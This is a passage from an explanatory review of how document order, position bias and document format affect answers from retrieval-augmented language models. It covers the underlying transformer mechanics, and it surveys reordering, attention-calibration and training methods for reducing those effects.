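| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.33 | 74.40 | 74.60 | 74.33 | 75.47 |

None of these orders did significantly better or worse than shuffling. The same was true for other retrievers and for ten passages instead of five, with one exception. When Qwen received ten passages from the dense retriever without a reranker, maximum relevance scored 71.00 and shuffling scored 68.87, a significant difference. But the experiments allow about 60 comparisons with shuffling, and at the 5% significance level about three would look significant by chance, so this one result is not much evidence that maximum relevance works.

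Cuconasu and colleagues explain the small effect by what good retrievers put at the top of the list. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A retriever gives high scores to passages that closely match the question. Many of these contain the answer, but a passage about the right subject with the wrong detail matches closely too.
2. Strong retrievers therefore bring up more relevant passages and more hard distractors. With the dense retriever and reranker, 53% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top five passages and 66% had one in the top ten. With BM25 alone, the figures were 37% and 51%.
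3. A rule that rearranges passages by rank can't separate the two kinds. When it puts the top passages in the model's favoured positions, it sometimes promotes the answer and sometimes promotes a hard distractor.
4. The gains on some questions and the losses on others roughly cancel, so average accuracy hardly changes.

In the bridge example, the travel site and the engineer's report might rank first and second. Putting one at the start of the list and the other at the end would give both more influence on the answer, but the model would still have to choose between 2019 and 2021.

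The explanation is plausible, and the controlled tests support its central premise that favoured positions increase the influence of both relevant and misleading passages. But the experiments with real search results don't isolate the cancellation between these two effects. A more direct test would remove the hard distractors from those lists and check whether order starts to matter again. Real lists also differ from the controlled ones in other ways that would weaken the effect of order. If three of five passages contain the answer, at least one will usually be in a good position, and if none do, reordering the passages can't help.

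The Llama models also had weaker position biases to begin with, so there was less bias to cancel. This may be partly because they could answer many of the questions without any documents. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions and 74.6% of the NQ questions this way, but only 49.6% of those from PopQA. The models had to rely more on the passages for PopQA, and the three smaller models showed stronger position effects there. A question about a little-known footbridge is more like those in PopQA, so the averages over all three sets may understate how much order matters for facts that a model hasn't memorised.

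Order may still have had some effect, because the researchers compared each arrangement only with shuffling, not with every other arrangement. For Qwen, the retrieved order, which is the default in a simple RAG system, scored 3.2 points below the best alternative. That gap could be partly due to chance, but it's about as large as the whole difference between positions in the controlled test. Reversing the list is easy, so a developer using that model could reasonably try it without expecting much improvement.

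### Why small tests mislead

Disagreements like these can also come from the choice of test questions. *Lost in the Evidence?* (May 2026) repeated earlier experiments on document order and context size with newer models, and identified the sampling of questions as a major source of variation. Small sets could hide or exaggerate an order effect. The researchers drew repeated subsets of different sizes to work out how many questions gave stable trends while keeping the experiments a reasonable size.

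A rough calculation shows how easily this happens. If a model's true accuracy is *a* and a test contains *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Cuconasu and colleagues found a 3.7-point difference between positions, using 1,500 questions in each part of their study. A difference that size would be easy to miss, or to produce by accident, with 100 questions, because at 80% accuracy the standard error is 4 points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,500. Asking the same questions in every order reduces the noise, but it doesn't help if the questions are unrepresentative, for example because the model already knows most of the answers.

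*Lost in the Evidence?* re-examined a recent industry study of RAG and traced discrepancies to that study's limited range of topics and its use of language models as judges. Cuconasu and colleagues also used a model as judge, but they checked it against a second model on 300 answers. The two models agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), though they could still share the same mistakes.

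In the reproducibility study, the effects of document order and context size depended strongly on retrieval quality and the choice of model, and conclusions from idealised tests did not always hold with real retrieval. This is a weaker claim than that of Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that order had little effect on their models with any of their retrievers, but it is probably safer to apply to a new system.

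### Slanted documents

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues examined how the slant of documents in particular positions affects the slant of a model's answers to questions with no single right answer. They asked four open models to choose between two options that were meant to be equally reasonable. In the political questions, one option leaned left and the other right. In the gender questions, the options were a man and a woman from history who both fitted a stated occupation.

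For each question, the software retrieved documents separately from two groups, such as left-leaning and right-leaning texts. It then filled each position in the list with a document from one group or the other, according to probabilities that the researchers set. By varying these probabilities position by position, they could estimate how much each position contributed to the final answers. They fitted a linear model which, leaving out any constant term, has the form

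$$R_b \approx \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p\,E_b^{\,p}$$

Here *R* is the overall lean of the answers, *E* is the average lean of the documents at position *p*, *k* is the number of documents, and the weight *w* measures how strongly that position affects the answers. The fitted model predicted the lean for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings, so it is a useful approximation but not always reliable.

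Changing a document's group changes the mix of views in the context as well as their order. The weights make it possible to separate the two. Suppose a document with lean *a* is at position *p* and one with lean *b* is at position *q*. If they trade places, the predicted change in the answers is

$$\Delta R_b = (w_p - w_q)(b - a)$$

In this model, order therefore affects the answer only if the two positions have different weights and the two documents have different leans. If the weights are equal, the answer depends only on the overall mix of documents.

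The weights differed from model to model, and each position had less influence as the list grew. Some positions had negative weights, meaning that a more right-leaning document there was associated with more left-leaning answers. That could be a contrast effect, in which the model reacts against a document, or an imperfect fit. The study doesn't support a general rule that the first document sets the political lean of an answer. But a search engine that regularly puts one side's documents in a position that a particular model weights heavily could tilt that model's answers, even if both sides supplied the same number of documents.

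### How often newer models change their answers

Changing the order of documents can change individual answers without changing average accuracy. If reversing the list corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same, but 20 users get a different answer. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, measured these changes directly in 18 multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They included Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much closer to the current frontier than the small Llama and Qwen models in other studies.

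For each question, they ran a model on six orderings of the same material and recorded a *flip* if the six answers were not all the same. The flip rate is the share of questions with at least one flip:

$$\mathrm{FlipRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the six answers to question } i \text{ are not all the same}\big]$$

The table shows three of their five tests for some of the models. In the first two, which use only text, the researchers reordered two to six whole documents in a ranked list in one test and shorter passages in an unranked list in the other. The third test mixes text and images, and a flip in that test means that another language model's verdict on whether the answer was correct changed.

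| Model | Ranked documents | Text passages | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 29% | 34% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 28% | 30% |

No model gave the same answers in every order. More capable models generally flipped their answers less often, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest, flipped on an average of 13.4% of questions across all five tests. Flips were most common with mixed text and images and least common with ranked documents.

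These rates include decoding noise as well as order effects. With six answers per question, if each answer had an independent 2% chance of differing from the model's usual one, about 11% of questions would show a flip (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11) even if document order had no effect. That matches the full rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on ranked documents.

Paruchuri and colleagues were aware of this problem and ran a control in which the two Gemini models received the same order six times. They then subtracted that flip rate from the one for different orders:

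$$\Delta_{\mathrm{order}} = \mathrm{FlipRate}_{\mathrm{perm}} - \mathrm{FlipRate}_{\mathrm{same}}$$

A substantial difference remained in the eight comparisons the researchers verified. These covered the order of images, of answer options and of passages for medical questions, but not the order of ranked documents. They also ran the comparisons at temperature 0, which reduces noise by making a model pick the most probable token. The Claude and OpenAI models with reasoning don't accept that setting, so their flip rates may contain more noise than Gemini's.

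Two other details probably push the document figures up. The software compared short answers as strings of text after some standardisation, so two wordings of the same answer could count as a flip. The researchers also kept questions whose answer might not be in the supplied documents, as happens in real searches, and a model that is guessing will be less consistent. The 8% to 33% range is therefore probably an upper estimate of how often order changed these models' answers. It doesn't count changes in which documents an answer cites.

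Images can also make the text around them more influential. In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) tested small multimodal models, including two medical ones that interpret X-rays with the help of retrieved text. The medical models' answers shared far more wording with the end of the retrieved text than with its beginning or middle, and accuracy was highest when the evidence appeared only in the last fifth. Accurate text sometimes led a model to abandon a correct answer it had given from the image alone. These results concern position within the retrieved text, so they don't show that the last document in a list would have the same advantage.

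Paruchuri and colleagues ran their tests between 4 and 25 May 2026, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models released since then. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests Astra, along with Claude and Gemini 2.5 models, on questions about long documents. It compares giving a model only the pages that contain the evidence with giving it the top three pages from a search. When the search found all the right pages, Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the search results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9 points lower. In 87% of those Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

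That comparison changes which pages a model receives, not their order, so a small loss for Astra doesn't show that it is insensitive to order. *RAG-Stress* (2026), which tests five models through their developers' APIs, moves the answer within a passage but keeps the document order fixed. A simple experiment is still missing for Astra, which would present the same full documents in several orders and repeat each order often enough to measure the decoding noise.

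## Why some positions weigh more, and how models can be changed

Document order changes answers partly because of how language models are designed. Nearly all are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer holds a vector for every token and uses attention to update it with information from other tokens. In most models that generate text, a rule called the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without this rule, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the training text.

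The mask makes the order of documents matter. If the travel site comes first and the engineer's report fourth, the model can use the travel site when it processes the report, but not the other way round.

### How the causal mask favours early text

Even a model that spread its attention evenly would favour early text. Suppose token *i* gives a weight of 1/*i* to each of tokens 1 to *i*. After one layer, the last token, *n*, has drawn equally on all *n* tokens, so there is no bias. In the second layer it again draws equally on all of them, but each one now carries information from the tokens before it. Information from token *j* can therefore reach token *n* through any token *i* from *j* to *n*. Each route contributes 1/*n* × 1/*i*, which gives token *j* a total influence of

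$$I_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_n - H_{j-1}}{n}$$

Here *H*ₖ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, and *H*₀ is 0. With four tokens, *H*₄ is about 2.083, so the first token's influence is 2.083/4, or 0.52. The table also includes results for a third layer.

| Token | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
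| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With two layers, token 1 has four routes to the last token and token 4 has only one. Each additional layer multiplies the number of routes from early tokens, and real models have dozens of layers.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general version in which attention can depend on what the tokens mean. In a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. The proof depends on softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Softmax can make a weight tiny but never zero, so some influence passes along every route the mask allows. Restricting each token to a window of nearby tokens slows the drift towards the first token but does not stop it.

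If this were the only effect, deep models would use only the beginning of their input. The uniform model leaves out the text's content, position encoding, the layers that process each token separately, and the effects of training. Wu and colleagues' proof allows for content, but both it and the uniform model omit residual connections, which carry a token's own information directly from one layer to the next.

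Trained models have attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a very large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token, and Wu and colleagues see it as a natural result of the mask. A sink there doesn't necessarily help the first document, because the first token of a real prompt is often a start marker or part of the developer's instructions.

### What favours recent text

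Models also need information about how far apart two tokens are, and the usual ways of providing it tend to favour nearby text. One method subtracts an amount from each attention score in proportion to distance. Within a single layer, the weight then falls exponentially with distance, but over many layers this competes with the growing number of routes from early tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that after about *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places back is proportional, up to bounded factors, to

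$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first part counts the routes that cover a distance of *x*, and the second is the fading, whose strength is *m*. Their product peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1). For example, with *m* = 0.1 and *t* = 24, the peak is about 228 tokens back. Doubling the depth *t* moves it to about 456 tokens, and increasing *m* brings it closer.

Many current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, RoPE also favours nearby text, but much more weakly.

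Residual connections give recent text a different advantage. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added them to the uniform model. Each token keeps a share 1 − α of its own vector and takes the remaining α from attention. With four tokens, two layers and α = ½, the tokens' influences from first to last are about 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39, which already form a lopsided U.

Chowdhury argues that the U shape is therefore present before training. To test this, he gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how much a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would change the final vector. The result closely followed the formula (rank correlation 0.99), and removing RoPE hardly changed it. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same shape, and so did the Qwen2 model after normal training.

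The peak at the end of Chowdhury's formula applies only to the last token. In a RAG prompt, that token is usually part of the question or an instruction, so the last document benefits only if something spreads the advantage to earlier tokens. Chowdhury says training does this. He also says his sensitivity measure does not directly measure whether a model retrieves the right fact.

The RoPE result is also narrower than it looks. An untrained model compares random vectors, and rotating random vectors makes no difference on average. Training changes those vectors, and RoPE did reduce the bias towards early text in Wu and colleagues' small trained networks. Chowdhury's suggestion that engineers are mistaken to work on position encodings goes further than his evidence.

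None of these components guarantees a particular bias, as *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows with small counterexamples. If the attention layers pass on no information, for instance, a causal mask can't favour early text. Two effects that are each strongest at the ends of a text can also cancel there. If one contributes 1, ½ and 1 to the beginning, middle and end, and the other contributes −1, ½ and −1, their sum is 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has any influence.

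### Where answers sit in the training data

A model can also learn to favour the positions where answers appeared during training. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items followed by a query, then give the label of the item that matched the query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, but no U-shaped preference for both ends appeared. The U-shape did appear when the match was always first or last in training, provided that the network had a position encoding. With only a causal mask, the network learned to favour the first item but not the last.

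This result and Chowdhury's claim that the U shape exists before training seem to conflict, but they can both be true because Wu and colleagues used networks without residual connections and measured accuracy rather than sensitivity. Qiao and colleagues' rerankers are a more realistic case of learned bias. They learned to favor early slots because they were trained on lists that a retriever had already sorted.

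Veseli and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the U-shaped curve fades in very long inputs because training texts are short. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists too little training on rare positions as one reason models use long contexts poorly.

### How well the theory fits real models

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the effects of the mask, residual connections and position encodings, which together often produce a U-shaped position bias. When checked against the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset, the theory's estimates had about 85% less error than estimates from attention alone, or from attention with a fixed residual share. This is good evidence that residual connections matter and that their strength varies.

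A token's influence on a model's internal vectors is weaker evidence about the model's answers, since a token can change those vectors without changing what the model writes. Most models also share the causal mask and residual connections, so these can't by themselves explain why Llama 2 did better when the answer came first among distractors while Mixtral did better when it came last. Depth, position encodings and training data could all contribute. Fitting the influence measured in existing models is much easier than predicting from a new model's design which documents it will favour.

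### Attention to whole documents

The theories describe tokens, but a RAG developer needs to know about documents. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng et al., 2025) measured how much attention a question's tokens give, on average, to each retrieved document. In ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, documents at the beginning and end of the list received more attention than those in the middle.

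The researchers then removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together, and the U shape disappeared. The causal mask and residual connections were still in place, which suggests that the pattern across documents depends partly on a learned response to their boundaries. Chowdhury's results support this. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's sensitivity peaked sharply at the joins, but the untrained model's did not. But removing punctuation also makes text harder to process, so the loss of boundaries may not fully explain the change.

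To check whether attention affects answers, Yi and colleagues arranged two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. The models were more accurate in the orders that gave the relevant documents the most attention. The earlier *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) also found that attention weights followed position in a task with 50 key-value pairs, and attributed position bias largely to them. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of attention, because moving a document changes more than the attention it receives.

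Yi and colleagues built a reordering method, AttnRank, on this pattern:

1. The software runs the model on up to a few hundred sample prompts and records the average attention to each document position. It uses the earliest layer, where position has the most effect compared with content.
2. A retriever ranks the documents for a new question.
3. The software puts the top-ranked document in the position with the most attention, the next in the position with the second most, and so on.

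The first step happens once for each model, so the method costs almost nothing when answering. These are the average accuracies for the ten models, in percent, with five documents per question:

| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Best document first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Best document last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Best documents at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
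| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

AttnRank beat random order by about two points on both datasets, but it beat putting the best document last by only 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, one of the simpler orders beat AttnRank.

These gains are still larger than those of Cuconasu and colleagues, who found almost no reliable advantage over shuffling. The retriever may explain some of the difference. Yi and colleagues used one designed for questions that need several facts, and its ranking may have better reflected which documents were useful.

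### Changing attention without retraining

Instead of moving documents to suit a model's attention, software can try to correct the attention itself. Yi and colleagues describe the average attention to a document in position *p* as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_p] = f(p) + \varepsilon_p$$

Part of the attention a document receives depends only on its position, and the rest depends on its content. In 2024, Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues proposed calibrating attention by subtracting the part due to position, and Chowdhury reports that this significantly improved the use of information in the middle. Suppose that any document would receive 30% of the attention in first place and 10% in third. If the travel site receives 33% in first place and the engineer's report receives 20% in third, the report scores higher after the subtraction, with 10 points against 3.

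This correction is accurate only to the extent that the two parts are additive. If the effect of position is larger among similar documents, as Hutter and colleagues' tests with distractors suggest, a single correction for each position will be too strong for some lists and too weak for others.

A more ambitious approach is to make the model process the documents as a set with no order, which requires changing both the attention mask and the position encoding. Position-invariant inference (PINE) does this without retraining, by modifying attention and reassigning positions. Set-LLM replaces the mask and the position encoding with versions made for sets, but the model then needs further training.

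PINE did badly in a comparison by Chu, Wang and colleagues (*Towards Order Fairness*, 2026). They tested Llama 3.2 3B on questions with five documents each, only one of them relevant, and shuffled the documents into eight orders. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with search results, PINE lowered accuracy from 58.72% to 52.23%. It also lowered the *consistency rate*, the average share of the eight orders that produced the model's most common answer, from 81.21% to 75.31%.

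That second result is strange, because a method that removes the effect of order should give the same answer every time. The implementation may not have removed the effect completely, or the model may have sampled its answers at random. PINE was also a competing method in this study, so the result is not a good reason to reject the approach.

Changing position encodings can also do little when the context is short. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-document test of Ms-PoE, which adjusts how attention fades with distance. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary RAG, at 45.48% versus 45.66% with Llama 3 8B and 47.88% versus 48.08% with Qwen3 8B. The five documents totalled less than 1,000 tokens, so a method that targets long distances had little to correct.

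### Teaching a model from its own best position

Training can also reduce position bias. It requires access to the model's weights, so developers who only call a commercial model through an API usually can't do it. Most of the tests use small open models, and the largest model in the training experiments below has 32 billion parameters.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *POSITION BIAS MITIGATES POSITION BIAS*, use the position where a model does well as a teacher for the others, a method they call Pos2Distill. They noticed that changing the order of documents often changed an answer at only a few decisive tokens. When they corrected the wrong token by hand, the model could go on to finish the answer correctly. For questions with a single answer-bearing document, the training works as follows:

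1. The original model answers with the answer-bearing document in first place.
2. The software moves that document to several other positions, typically four to six.
3. Training adjusts the model so that, from each of these positions, it gives the tokens of the first answer about the same probabilities as the original model did.
4. Positions where the probabilities differ more get more weight.
5. A separate term in the training objective stops performance in first place from deteriorating too far.

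The third step minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}(R \mid \text{first place})\;\|\;P_{\text{trained}}(R \mid \text{place } i)\big)$$

*R* is the answer from the first step. The table shows how Qwen1.5 7B's accuracy on NQ changed as Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method. Each question came with 20 documents.

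| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Matching probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| With more weight on hard positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| With first place protected | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Matching probabilities alone made the model steadier but lowered its score for the first position by almost 12 points. The full method reduced that drop to 3.7 points. Training the model to repeat the first answer, without matching the probabilities, gave an average of 60.2, slightly worse than no training.

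This model got worse when the document containing the answer came first, which is where a good retriever often puts it. The average gain in the other four positions was 9.9 points. If the document is equally likely to be in any of those four when it isn't first, the training improves results overall unless the document comes first in more than about 73% of searches. A developer could measure how often their retriever puts it first before choosing this method.

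The improvement also carried over to longer lists. Training a Mistral 7B model on lists of 20 documents reduced the gap between its best and worst positions from 17.8 to 3.0 points when it was given 50 documents. For Qwen2.5 32B, given 30 documents from NQ, training reduced the gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

For questions that need facts from two documents, Wang and colleagues use a different teacher. The original model writes out its reasoning with the two documents placed last, next to each other and in logical order. The trained model then learns to produce the same reasoning when the documents are elsewhere. On two-step questions from the dataset MuSiQue, Qwen2.5 7B's gap fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points. Its accuracy also rose by more than 12 points in every arrangement, but a competing method that trained on worked reasoning without focusing on position produced most of that rise too, so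 the narrower gap is clearer evidence that training across positions helped.

### Training on disagreements between orders

The order of the other documents still affects a model's answers when the answer-bearing document is in a good position. Zhang and colleagues kept that document in a fixed place among five and reordered the other four. They measured how often reordering produced a hallucinated answer across 1,000 questions. With Llama 3 8B, the rate was 50.8% even when the answer-bearing document came first, and 84.4% when it came last. Like a flip rate, this measure can be high because the four documents have 24 possible orders.

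Their method, Stable-RAG, looks for these disagreements and trains on them:

1. The model processes each question with its five documents in all 120 possible orders. The software records the last token's vector in the final layer just before the model starts to answer.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. The orders in one group usually lead to the same answer, so the model writes out only one answer per group.
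3. The software compares these answers with the correct one. It leaves out questions that the model answers correctly in every order.
4. If some orders give a right answer and others a wrong one, the most common right answer becomes the preferred response and the most common wrong answer the rejected one.
5. If every order gives a wrong answer, the preferred response is the correct answer when the documents contain it, and "I don't know" when they don't.
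6. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones.

The clusters predicted the answers fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues used one answer to predict the rest of its cluster, the F1 score was 83.9 for Llama 3 8B and 87.6 for Qwen3 8B. Separate clusters emerged mainly in the middle and later layers, while Yi and colleagues found that position affected attention most in the earliest layers. A small early difference in attention may grow into a different answer later, but neither study traced this.

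Stable-RAG raised Llama 3's average accuracy on three datasets from 45.66% to 52.34%, and Qwen3's from 48.08% to 50.27%. Standard DPO, which teaches a model to prefer right answers without comparing orders, brought Llama 3 to an average of about 50.3%, so ordinary preference training, rather than comparing orders, accounts for roughly two thirds of Llama 3's gain. Stable-RAG beat standard DPO in five of six comparisons and lost on HotpotQA with one of the two retrievers.

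Stable-RAG also left a lot of sensitivity to order. In the test that reordered the other documents, the failure rate fell from 50.8% to 28.3% when the document containing the answer came first, and from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. Pos2Distill did nearly as well, with 29.5% and 73.2%. Stable-RAG's main advantage over Pos2Distill was higher accuracy.

The trained model needs no extra computation to answer a question, but preparing its training data takes a lot. Writing out only one answer per cluster cut the labelling work to about a third, but finding the clusters still requires running the model on all 120 orders of five documents. Ten documents would have more than 3.6 million orders, so the procedure would have to use a sample of them.

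### Rewarding right answers in every order

A simpler idea is to fine-tune a model on several shuffled copies of each question. This worked for Qiao and colleagues' reranker, but it usually lowered accuracy in Chu and colleagues' tests of small question-answering models. Llama 3.2 3B became more consistent on SearchQA but less accurate, so it gave the same wrong answers more often. On SQuAD v2, accuracy fell by more than 15 points and consistency fell too. Overfitting is a possible reason, since the model trained on eight copies of the same 2,000 questions.

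Chu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In their method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), the model answers each question with its documents in eight orders and receives a reward *R* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two scores determine how strongly training encourages an answer:

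$$A_{\text{group}} = \bar{R} - b \qquad\qquad A_{\text{ind}} = R - \bar{R}$$

Here *R̄* is the average reward over the eight orders of the question, and *b* is the average over all questions in the batch. The first score favours questions that the model answers correctly in most orders, and the second favours the right answers within a question. DGAO combines them as

$$A = \alpha A_{\text{group}} + (1-\alpha)A_{\text{ind}}$$

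The main experiments set α to 0.5, which cancels out *R̄* and leaves *A* = ½(*R* − *b*). A right answer then gets the same credit whether the model got that question right in two orders or in all eight. So at this setting the method rewards being right and has no separate reward for stability, though a model that is right in every order is also consistent.

Unlike methods that compare answers only within a question, DGAO still reinforces the answers when all eight are right. Those methods give them no credit because none is better than the others. When Chu and colleagues removed the group score, accuracy on SearchQA stayed well above that of ordinary fine-tuning, but consistency fell slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

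The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent. In the last row, the researchers put the relevant document first, which a real system could do only if it had already identified it.

| Method | SearchQA accuracy | SearchQA consistency | SQuAD v2 accuracy | SQuAD v2 consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.72 | 81.21 | 73.73 | 88.98 |
| Instruction to ignore order | 58.35 | 81.08 | 73.37 | 89.14 |
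| Fine-tuning on shuffled copies | 56.34 | 86.45 | 58.11 | 82.62 |
| PINE | 52.23 | 75.31 | 66.91 | 81.75 |
| DGAO | 62.51 | 84.72 | 75.44 | 89.60 |
| Relevant document first | 62.49 | 87.99 | 75.21 | 92.35 |

The DGAO model, given documents in random order, was about as accurate as the ordinary model given the relevant document first. Its consistency improved less, by 3.5 points on SearchQA and 0.6 on SQuAD v2. It also had more training. The ordinary model was trained on 2,000 examples per task in a single order, while the DGAO model was trained on 16,000 reordered examples made from the same questions.

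The instruction in the second row, "please do not consider the order of text when answering", changed accuracy and consistency by less than half a point across all five of the study's tasks. This was one wording on one small model, and a larger model might respond better. But the instruction only adds tokens to the input, and the model still processes the documents in sequence, with the same mask and position encoding.

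## Preferences between prose, tables and markup

Documents that disagree often differ in format as well as position. Suppose the travel site gives the Tarn Hollow footbridge's reopening date as 2019 in a sentence, while the engineer's report gives it as 2021 in a table. Even if both documents reach the context intact, the model may be more likely to use the date written in prose.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Format as a Prior*, tested for such preferences by giving models two contradictory claims, with the evidence for each in one of four formats:

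- *Text* is ordinary prose.
- A *table* has labelled columns and rows, written in the markup that Wikipedia uses.
- An *infobox* is a list of labelled values, like the summary box on a Wikipedia page. It might include "reopened = 2021".
- A *knowledge graph* is a list of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "(Tarn Hollow footbridge, reopened_in, 2021)".

### Twelve thousand contradictions

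The claims came from ConflictBank, a public dataset of contradictory evidence. Liu and colleagues sampled 4,000 entries, each with one factual claim and three counterclaims, and paired the factual claim with each counterclaim to get 12,000 contradictions. The test then worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini converted the passages behind the two claims into randomly chosen formats. If the chosen format was text, the passage stayed as it was.
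2. The software put the two pieces of evidence in random order.
3. A model read both and answered a question about them, with an instruction to be concise.
4. GPT-4o mini judged three times whether the answer supported one claim, the other or both, and the majority verdict counted.

To exclude claims a model had already learned, Liu and colleagues also asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and kept only the claims that model never produced. People checked 600 of the conversions and found that 592 preserved the facts. In a separate check, people agreed with 599 of 600 verdicts from GPT-4o mini.

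Some of the evidence is implausible. One passage, for example, reports a politician's resignation in 2042. Because the formats were chosen at random, such passages should be spread about evenly across them and can't explain a consistent preference for one format.

The ten models were GPT-4o mini and nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about current frontier models.

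Two measures summarise the answers. If *n*ₐ answers support only the claim in format A, *n*ᵦ support only the claim in format B, and *n*₂ give both, then

$$\text{format preference ratio} = \frac{n_a}{n_a+n_b} \qquad\qquad \text{dual coverage rate} = \frac{n_2}{n_a+n_b+n_2}$$

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received an infobox with four entries and a text. It gave only the infobox's claim 482 times, only the text's claim 1,180 times and both 185 times. The format preference ratio, which is the infobox's share of the one-sided answers, is therefore 482/1,662, or 0.29. The dual coverage rate is 185/1,847, or 0.10. A ratio of 0.5 means no preference, and with 1,662 one-sided answers, chance would rarely move it more than 0.025 from that value.

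### Answers that mention only one side

The models' average dual coverage rates ranged from 3% to 24% when the two formats differed, and from 11% to 44% in a control where both sides were text. The instruction to be concise probably lowered all of these figures, since the shortest answer includes only one claim, but it applied in both conditions and so can't explain the difference.

The next table averages the ten models' results, using the raw counts that Liu and colleagues published.

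| Formats compared | Format preference ratio for the first | Dual coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph and text | 0.51 | 11% |
| Infobox and text | 0.29 | 8% |
| Table and text | 0.27 | 13% |
| Knowledge graph and infobox | 0.75 | 10% |
| Knowledge graph and table | 0.72 | 12% |
| Infobox and table | 0.54 | 24% |
| Text and text | – | 30% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a difference in format alone makes a model less likely to consider both sources. But when the sources were an infobox and a table, which also differ in format, the models mentioned both claims almost as often as they did with two texts. Infoboxes and tables are both short and dense, so a mismatch in length or detail could partly explain the effect in other pairings.

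Dual coverage did not rise steadily with model size among the four Qwen3 models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters.

### Why the ranking of formats changed

From this first experiment, Liu and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which models favour text and knowledge graphs over infoboxes and tables. But a later experiment, which matched the facts in the text and the structured version, gave a different order:

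| Format | Ratio against text, first experiment | Ratio against text, matched facts |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.27 | 0.398 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.51 | 0.336 |
| Infobox | 0.29 | 0.235 |

Tables moved from last place to first, and knowledge graphs no longer ranked equally with text. The conversion instructions may explain much of this change. In the first experiment, they didn't fix how many facts GPT-4o mini should include, and for knowledge graphs they specified one triple per distinct fact. In Liu and colleagues' examples, one news story about a politician became ten triples, while a long scene about her became a table with one row and four columns. The knowledge graph also contained the main claim twice, once as the position she "holds" and once as what she "is recognized as".

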